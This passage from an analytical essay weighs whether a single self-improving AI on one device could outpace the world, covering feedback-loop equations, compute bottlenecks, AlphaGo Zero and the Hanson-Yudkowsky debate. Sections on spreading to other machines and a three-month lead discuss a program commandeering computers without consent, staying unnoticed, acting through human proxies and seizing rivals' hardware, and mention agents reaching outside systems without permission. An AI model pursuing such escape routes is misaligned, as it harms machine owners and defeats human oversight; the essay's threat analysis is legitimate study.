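Here a is how strongly a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one turn to the next, and if R is below 1, it dies away. An extra gain can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time for one turn, no matter how much research a system does.

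If R is 1.2 and a turn takes five years, an extra gain takes at least 19 years to double. With one-day turns, it could double in under four days. A device therefore needs both short turns and a loop strong enough to keep R above 1. Karpathy's autoresearch experiment had turns of about five minutes, but the changes went into a small model that the agent never used for its own work, so χ was zero and therefore R was too.

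A device that adjusts its own weights would have a χ above zero, because the adjusted model does the next round of research. Whether R could stay above 1 is much less certain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a useful test, which is whether a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and whether such gains continue along a chain of successors. A rising score isn't enough to pass this test. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine got much better at repairing software, but that doesn't establish that its later versions found improvements more easily than its earlier ones.

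If the program is free to spread, a loop that soon stalls may still be enough, because C begins to grow once the program obtains other machines. A company's loop can also include its customers, who pay for a better AI and so provide money for more chips.

A lone device also misses gains from other researchers. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can reach runaway improvement together even if none of them could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's. Together they have an R of 1.1. A sealed device with an R of 0.7 would slow down while the field around it accelerated.

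### Whether any loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has already reached the threshold. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, hardware or other outside inputs, which is what a device on its own would need. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to be greater than 1:

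- how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. They estimate that each has roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1.
- how many points an AI gains on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. They estimate 6.5.
- how much each point on the index adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

The product is greater than 1 only if each point adds at least 15% to research productivity. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude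 that the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet.

They think the fourfold figure is itself too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Speeding up engineers also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because much of research consists of running experiments.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, though. Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year, not 3×. If research effort still tripled each year, the ratio would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% a point, below 9%. The loop would then already sustain itself if the staff's estimate were right.

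Cunningham and colleagues also find signs that the loop is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, up from half for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But AI systems still do poorly on complicated debugging, and the gains may be limited to work that a computer can check easily.

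Full automation of AI development wouldn't guarantee runaway improvement either. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even then, each successor could be a smaller improvement than the one before.

All these measurements come from companies with enormous amounts of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that training methods have improved only about 1.5× a year at small scale. If research effort still tripled each year and the other figures stayed the same, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 42% for progress at that scale to sustain itself.

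## What the machine needs from outside: experiments, data and chips

The growth equation treats research mainly as thinking, but AI research also requires experiments, data and manufactured chips. Premise 5 is that a single device can complete the whole process without running short of any of these.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Many ideas for improving an AI model fail, and researchers usually find out by training a model and testing it. Research therefore takes both thinking and computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well more of one can make up for less of the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using 3% more computing per researcher, σ is 3 and the two are easy to swap.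 If companies change nothing, σ is 0 and extra thinking is useless without extra computing.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and γ is the weight on computing. Suppose computing and thinking have equal weight, K and L both start at 1, and L then grows 100-fold while K stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1 (a limiting case of the formula). If σ is 0.5, it rises less than twofold, and even unlimited thinking would only double it.

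If σ is above 1, a runaway on fixed hardware depends on the returns parameter. If σ is below 1, research effort can't grow beyond a certain limit. A runaway would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data cover staff, wages, chip rental prices and training computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that response implies a σ of 2.58, which favors a runaway on a machine with fixed hardware.

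But as models grow, a given amount of computing allows fewer large experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many training runs of the largest current size a company could do with its research computing. The price of such a run rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. They now estimated σ at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, more thinking brings almost no progress without more large experiments.

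The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant over time, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different split for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way.

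*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the middle case, where σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing contributes about two thirds of research effort. If so, holding computing fixed would cut the returns to research to a third of their previous value, which puts all their central estimates below 1, the level needed for a runaway. They propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* named experimental computing as a possible bottleneck but left a full account of it to future research.

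### Getting more from small experiments

Cleverer researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's similarly titled paper, argues this at length. Economists have estimated σ at 0.7 for workers and machinery in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, this would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold on today's hardware. Forethought finds this ceiling implausibly low, because manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster. Eight human AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one, and their median guess was six times. Better researchers can choose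 more promising ideas, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones.

More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of experiments near the largest size, because a company would use the same gain to make its largest models more powerful. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world's AI chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the chip supply, yet progress did not slow. This is a good reply to the claim that large experiments are essential. But total computing power grew enormously over those years, so we can't infer from them how fast progress would be with a fixed amount.

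Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. That estimate is for research done on a company's hardware.

The history of the field gives some support to both sides. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the largest advances in AI methods had needed large amounts of computing. A commenter replied that researchers had found three of them, including the Transformer, with experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about a ten-millionth of the computation in the largest current training runs, and the device could do it in about seven hours. Both may be right, since researchers can discover a method at small scale and still need large runs to learn how useful it is.

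Small experiments are less of a handicap for a device that stays on its own. A company that tests an idea at 10¹⁹ FLOP has to guess how it will perform in a training run millions of times larger, but for a device that trains each successor for a month (about 10²¹ FLOP), the full run is only about 100 times larger than the test.

The device's one chip has to do both the thinking and the experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the size of an AI workforce from the amount of text it produces. They assume that an AI writes about 500,000 word fragments to do a human researcher's day of work. Suppose the device runs a model with 100 billion internal numbers at a fifth of the chip's full speed, producing 2,000 fragments a second. If such a model could do expert research, the device could do the work of about 350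 human researchers. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain allows only two. Chan and colleagues accept that their own figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

If the device spends half its time on experiments, it has about 170 researchers, each with 10¹⁷ FLOP of experiments a day, enough for roughly one of Karpathy's five-minute training runs. An experiment like the one behind the Transformer would use up one researcher's share for 100 days, although the whole group could run one or two a day by pooling its compute. A data centre that divided its time the same way would give each researcher the same amount of compute, but it could pool far more for a single large experiment.

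### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, and after each game it adjusted its neural network to predict good moves and the winner more accurately. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

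AlphaGo Zero needed no outside data because the rules of Go are short and a computer can apply them exactly. Every finished game has a definite winner, so the program always had a correct result to learn from, and it could play as many games against itself as its hardware allowed.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He had argued in 2008 that a good design could matter more than a large stock of accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky later added that Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to much stronger in about two years. Improving and simplifying the design had been enough, even though no program had redesigned itself.

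Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. He said most practical problems take complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty is managing all the detail. Christiano has offered a different explanation for the sudden jump, that few people were competing to build Go programs. He expects smaller jumps in crowded industries.

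Hanson is right that the result covers only one kind of problem, since AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Yudkowsky is also right that, on problems of that kind, a machine can surpass human knowledge without using human records. So AlphaGo Zero supports premise 5 for tasks that a computer can score exactly and practise easily.

Even AlphaGo Zero needed much more hardware to learn than to play. The finished program played on one machine with four of Google's AI chips. In training it spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a 200-move game took 80 seconds. One machine playing the training games one after another would have needed more than 12 years, so DeepMind must have had about 1,500 games in progress at once. People also wrote the learning method, which AlphaGo Zero never changed.

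### Learning from the real world

A computer can score the results of much AI research, as it can in Go and did in Karpathy's autoresearch experiment. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding already relies on models that attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Biology may depend more on slow, expensive laboratory tests.

They also expect the supply of Internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. That shortage hardly affects a single device, which would need decades to train even a small model on the text that already exists.

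A harder problem is that the text may be the wrong kind. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good only at what it can practise, and that most work leaves behind descriptions and advice, not a record of the work itself. Code is an exception because the program is the finished product. For most other jobs, he says, training on existing text is like training AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on chess commentary instead of chess games. He concludes that broad ability will come only from using AI on real problems, which is slow and costly, even if AI does all AI research.

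Reed thinks learning more from each example wouldn't help where no relevant examples exist, and he doubts that simulation can supply them. An AI that has never done a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate, and it may learn to do well in the simulation but badly at the job. He points out that on one popular test of software repair, human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. Simulating a market is harder still, because some information about what customers want doesn't exist until they choose.

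Reed warns that his essay contains "bombastic claims", and much of his case rests on analogies. His argument is about data centres full of AI researchers, but it applies at least as strongly to a single device, which has far fewer real customers to practise on. If he is right, a sealed machine could become excellent at programming but remain poor at running a company or negotiating a treaty.

This need not stop the machine from improving itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones have to feed back into the next round. Self-improvement could therefore accelerate while most other abilities lagged behind. Premise 5 is much easier to defend for an explosion in these narrow abilities than for one in every ability.

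A narrow explosion might still produce a machine that can learn new jobs very quickly. Byrnes expects this of an AI with a brain-like learning method. Reed replies that researchers couldn't compare learning methods without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Games, puzzles and programming tasks would provide some range, though, and people regularly learn jobs that didn't exist when they were at school. Reed's argument is more convincing against the claim that a machine could already be skilled at everything before it has any contact with the outside world than against the claim that it could become so after a few weeks of practice there.

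### Three feedback loops

Even if a device gets the experiments and data it needs, it still has the same chip. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) identify three loops in which better AI could lead to still better AI, by improving software, designing better chips, or running the factories that make more chips. They expect AI to take over the work in that order, with each loop adding to the ones already running.

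| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate | Can the loop run inside one device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model; much less to adjust one | About 50% | Yes |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips | About 75% | No |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | No |

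The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table because each row has more ways to keep growth going than the one above. A device confined to the software loop has the shortest delays but the lowest chance of acceleration. The 50% is for a software loop that can use a whole industry's computing power, and the three-month training time is for a data centre.

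A device could contribute to the chip loops by designing a better chip, since that work consists of thinking and simulation. But it would have to send the design to a factory and pay for the chips. According to Davidson and colleagues, a factory can start making a new design within weeks, but making enough to match the existing stock of AI chips might take about a year. And the new chips would run in other machines unless somebody opened the device and installed them.

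Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* explains why physical production would lag behind. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. A new factory now takes one to two years to build. Forethought estimates that, with AI directing the work, robots able to build more robots might at first double their numbers in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Such growth could greatly increase the supply of chips, but none of it could happen inside one computer.

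### Spreading to other machines

If the process only has to start on one device, the program can look for more hardware instead of waiting for a better chip. Each extra machine would add computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, so spreading would help whether σ is high or low. But the rate of progress would grow more slowly than the number of machines. If doubling the research effort raises the rate of progress by only 41%, as in the earlier example, 100 similar machines would make progress ten times as fast as one.

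Copies of the program on separate machines could work on separate ideas and send each other short reports, which takes little bandwidth. Training one large model together is much harder. Usually, each machine processes its own share of the text, and after every step the machines combine their calculated changes to all the model's internal numbers. If the model has 10 billion of these numbers, at two bytes each, every machine has to send about 20 gigabytes per step. This takes 0.4 seconds over a data-centre link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. It takes more than two hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, though the step itself may have taken only seconds.

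Less frequent exchanges reduce the problem. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which machines train separately for about 500 steps before they combine their results. On the same home connection, the delay would average 16 seconds a step. The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines in several countries, though each machine had eight H100s. The method also requires every machine to hold the whole model. Training a model of that size at 12 bytes per parameter takes 120 gigabytes, which fits in a B200's memory but is five times what an RTX 4090 has. Scattered home computers could therefore run small experiments more easily than they could train a large successor. To train one, the program would do much better with machines in a data centre, whose operators can see who is using them.

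Renting 1,000 chips at about $3 per chip per hour, the price in the nanochat run, would cost $2.2 million a month, and renting 100,000 would cost about $220 million. A program that earned $6 an hour from each rented chip could pay the rent and rent another chip for each one it had. It would first need paying customers and an account with a supplier, and probably a person or company willing to act for it. AI companies have all of these, yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that outside investors, rather than customers, fund most of their spending. A program trying to stay unnoticed could hardly raise money that way.

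The program might instead use machines without their owners' consent. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which AI agents reached outside systems without permission, but those agents ran in data centres and were not part of a self-improvement loop. Models that fit on one device have recently trailed the leading ones by about a year, so a small machine may soon run an AI with abilities similar to those agents'. The program would also have to keep its new machines long enough to use them. A seven-hour experiment might finish before anyone noticed, but a three-month training run would give the owners much longer to find it and switch it off.

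## One machine against the rest of the world

If a program takes over other people's computers, some owners will sooner or later try to get them back, and many of those owners will have their own AI. Premise 6 is that the machine stays ahead of all these owners.

### Hanson's argument about competition

Hanson has made the best-known case against premise 6. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that he expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task, and that this might greatly speed up the whole economy. He couldn't see why one small project would gain so much more than everyone else. His argument goes roughly like this:

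1. The project starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and one person with ordinary tools can usually beat its machine.
2. Everyone else is already trying to improve software, so the project has to improve faster than all of them together.
3. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that helps the other projects too.
4. The project can keep its improvements secret, but then it can't sell them to pay for more research, and nobody outside will build on them or trade ideas for them.

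If the project starts with a thousandth of the world's ability to innovate and matches everyone else combined in four weeks, its ability must double about ten times, or about once every three days. Hanson's figure for the world economy's doubling time is 15 years, about 2,000 times as long.

Bostrom's graph of the takeoff shows the abilities of one person and of all humanity as flat lines. Hanson inferred that, in this picture, the project shares nothing and everyone else's tools barely improve. Flat lines are reasonable if the takeoff lasts a few weeks, but whether it could be that fast is the point in dispute.

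Hanson's picture of a blacksmith who forges an entire "industry" by himself makes the same point. *Tracing the steps*, an essay on the 2011 debate, describes his related example of Edinburgh, which gained something from industrialising early but didn't take over the world. The British Empire, with the help of industry, later covered about a quarter of the world's land, which makes the example weaker than it looks. But that expansion took more than a century, and other countries had copied British machines long before it ended.

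### What decides how far a winner pulls ahead

In 2008, Hanson treated this as a question about how much better the best product in any competition, even one between lawnmower makers, will be than the second best. He writes in the fourth chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and shrinks if competitors can learn about one another's work or need to buy parts from each other.

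Hanson thought the gaps between leaders and their rivals had shrunk over history. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists left plenty of competitors. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added factors that favour a runaway winner. Competitors with very different designs will get very different results. Results also diverge when a competitor can quickly use its output as input to its next round, as a self-improving AI does. Any number of people can use the same good idea, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet can then defend them against other AIs.

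His point about designs supports a wider claim he made in the debate, that insights may not transfer between AI projects. Suppose one AI stores its knowledge in a neural network and another stores it in logical formulas. If the first finds a better way to arrange its network, the second can't use the discovery because it has no network. If insights don't transfer, each project has to make most of its own discoveries, and a lucky find by one doesn't help the others.

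Nearly all the leading models so far are Transformers, so a technique that works in one laboratory usually works in another. A fundamentally new method, such as the one Byrnes expects, could change this, but only until other people learned what it was. If the core of intelligence is simple, it would also be easy to steal, because an employee could memorize it. The method would be less likely to leak from a lone device than from a company, since the device has no employees.

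Bostrom expected a single winner mostly because of timing. He used cases such as nuclear weapons to gauge how far apart rival projects might be. The United States first tested a nuclear bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. If a takeoff lasts days and the next project is years behind, the first project completes its takeoff before the second begins. It could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that controls the world. But he also thought a takeoff might last months or years, in which case several AI companies a few months apart could be going through one at the same time.

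### A three-month lead

The value of a short lead depends on how capability grows. Suppose project B does exactly what project A does, three months later, and neither learns from the other. If growth is exponential and capability doubles every 12 months, A is always 19% ahead. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, as in the growth equation with r equal to 2.

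| Months after A is at level 1 | A and B, exponential growth | A's lead | A and B, faster growth | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 and 1.7 | 1.19× | 2 and 1.6 | 1.25× |
| 18 | 2.8 and 2.4 | 1.19× | 4 and 2.7 | 1.5× |
| 21 | 3.4 and 2.8 | 1.19× | 8 and 4 | 2× |
| 23 | 3.8 and 3.2 | 1.19× | 24 and 6 | 4× |
| 23½ | 3.9 and 3.3 | 1.19× | 48 and 6.9 | 7× |

One danger of self-improving AI, according to Ord, is that it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a single winner more likely.

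A's lead becomes infinite at month 24 only if the loop can run infinitely fast, and Ord points out that no real loop can. If no doubling can take less than a month, A's three-month lead ends up as three doublings, which makes A eight times as capable as B.

The lead never grows when measured in time. If both projects level off at a thousand times the starting level, A gets there just before month 24 and B just before month 27, and then they are equal again. A has about three months to turn its advantage into something lasting, such as control of B's computers. That might be plenty of time for a superintelligence, but the equation doesn't guarantee it. Leaks would shorten the lead. If B could copy each of A's advances within a month, A would be only twice as capable at month 23 instead of four times.

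A small machine is more likely to be B than A. The models that fit on one device have recently trailed the leading models by about a year, so faster growth would increase the data centre's advantage. The device would also improve more slowly. In the growth equation with r at 1.2, Colossus makes progress 224 times as fast as a single B200 running the same software. For the B200 to match Colossus's percentage growth, its software would have to be about 560 billion times as efficient (224⁵). With r at 2, the software would have to be 224 times as efficient.

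A device that stays on its own hardware could therefore advance faster than the rest of the world only after a discovery far beyond anything its rivals had. A smaller discovery could be enough for a program that spreads to other machines, if it could use its advantage to get more hardware before its rivals caught up.

### Weaker versions come first

Christiano thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, but he doubts that one project will take everyone by surprise. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that AI will already have large effects. To make this view testable, he predicts that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

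Suppose a new method will eventually make AI research ten times as productive, and an early version makes it 30% more productive. Every AI company would pay heavily for that early version. Rivals would buy it, copy it or work out how it was done, so by the time somebody finished the full version, everyone else would already have something nearly as good.

Nuclear weapons are the standard counterexample. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so a bomb with half the necessary uranium doesn't produce a nuclear explosion. Christiano accepts that such jumps happen but considers them rare. He argues that human evolution, in which a modest change from an ape's brain led to spaceflight, differs from AI development. Natural selection wasn't optimizing for engineering ability, so apes had far less of it than brains like theirs could support. AI developers, by contrast, constantly look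 for useful abilities and sell them as soon as they find them.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a company could surprise its competitors, but it is less reliable for a hidden device. The device could go through the weaker stages in a few days without producing anything for sale. The argument would then depend on other people having found weak versions of the method themselves. That is likely if many people are working on the same method, but much less likely for the neglected kind of method Byrnes has in mind, whose early versions might look useless.

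### What happened after the debate

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the AI industry of 2026 very accurately.

| Question | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the leading AI? | A small team with a few deep insights | Many firms that sell one another improvements | A few companies with enormous budgets, each training whole models |
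| Where does its ability come from? | A better design | A large stock of accumulated knowledge and tools | One general design, trained on a huge stock of human text |
| Can one project keep its advances to itself? | Perhaps for long enough to win | Not for long | Rivals usually follow within months |

Hanson favored accumulated knowledge, so he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984. He was right that a capable AI would need a vast number of such facts. But a general learning method extracted them from ordinary text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

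The best evidence on who gets ahead comes from Epoch AI, which measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to take the lead, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition and smaller jumps. It says the lead changed hands 17 times, but this overstates the turnover because Epoch AI counts models, not companies. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also had the top model for most of the year to June 2026.

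OpenAI's rivals were never far behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 outscored OpenAI's best model of December 2025 within two months, although OpenAI released a slightly higher-scoring model the same day. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

Open models have also stayed close. Epoch AI first estimated their average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index. It later estimated four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by seven on average.

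These short lags fit Hanson's view that information leaks, but they depend partly on whether the leaders sell access to their models. Followers can train on a leading model's answers only if they can use the model. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might stop selling access despite the lost revenue.

Releases also don't reveal everything a company has. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were using it to fix bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the rise. But if leading companies give defenders their best models first, a small machine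 that later tries to break into other computers will find fewer ways in.

None of this tests premise 6 under the conditions that matter most. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, but the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet, so the past few years may resemble the exponential column of the table, in which rivals stay close. The record is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team getting there first, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once growth became faster than exponential.

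### The society as the unit that improves

Some critics think that comparing one machine with the world is a mistake, because intelligence belongs to groups. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued this in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed anything more intelligent than themselves. People solve hard problems with languages, books and computers that others made. In his view, civilisation as a whole improves itself, and AI will become another part of it.

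Chollet also pointed out that scientific discoveries already lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thought progress had been roughly steady while the number of scientists grew exponentially. New results become harder to find, and researchers in larger communities spend more effort keeping up with one another.

His argument shows that a brain needs a culture, but a device with a downloaded model already has much of one. Nobody has set off an intelligence explosion alone, but people can't copy themselves or edit their own brains, so this is weak evidence about programs that can.

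In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, takes an even broader view. He says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in corporations, democracies and religions. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management that gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process. This made them better at improving their own part of it, though none had to understand everything that goes into a car.

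Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply this idea to current AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the picture of one mind bootstrapping itself is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to produce the next jump together. If they are right, policies designed to prevent a lone superintelligence are aimed at something that may never exist.

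They also offer evidence from inside AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, produce something like a conversation between people who question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this style, they found that it helped explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the style becomes more common when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

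The finding is evidence that argument is useful, but not that it requires many machines. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, which fit on one gaming graphics card if each is stored in half a byte. If one such model can generate a useful debate on its own, a single device can run it.

Genewein and colleagues treat cooperation between many AIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside greater scale, new methods and self-improvement, and expect that several could operate at once. AI agents might specialise and form a fully automated corporation. An AI chief executive could talk to thousands of employees directly, whereas a human one needs layers of managers to reach that many.

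Cooperation could also become a form of self-improvement. When agents specialise, they save resources, which the group can use to add more agents and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. On one device this process would soon slow down, because each additional agent takes computing time from the others.

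Their standard for superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years of work. By the more generous estimate, a device could do the work of about 350 researchers, so it would need nearly 290 years to match that. It could meet the standard sooner only by thinking much better than the experts do.

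### Whether copies count as one system

Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of running copies of a model. The copies have the same weights and can pass on what they learn far more completely than people can, including by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights. But each copy has its own instructions and its own record of its current task, and the copies may run on computers thousands of kilometres apart.

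Copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes, which makes combining their answers less useful. Suppose 101 advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together. They observe that today's groups often save time by working in parallel, with little specialisation.

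Premise 6 depends mainly on who benefits when one copy finds an improvement. If all the other copies adopt it within minutes and nobody else can get it, the copies compete with the world as one system. If they work for different customers who sell the results, they belong to the wider economy, even though their weights are identical.

By this standard, 300 copies on one chip and 300,000 in a company's data centres can each be a single competitor, though the second group is a thousand times larger. A program on 1,000 home computers could be one too, but its opponents would have to find it in 1,000 places.
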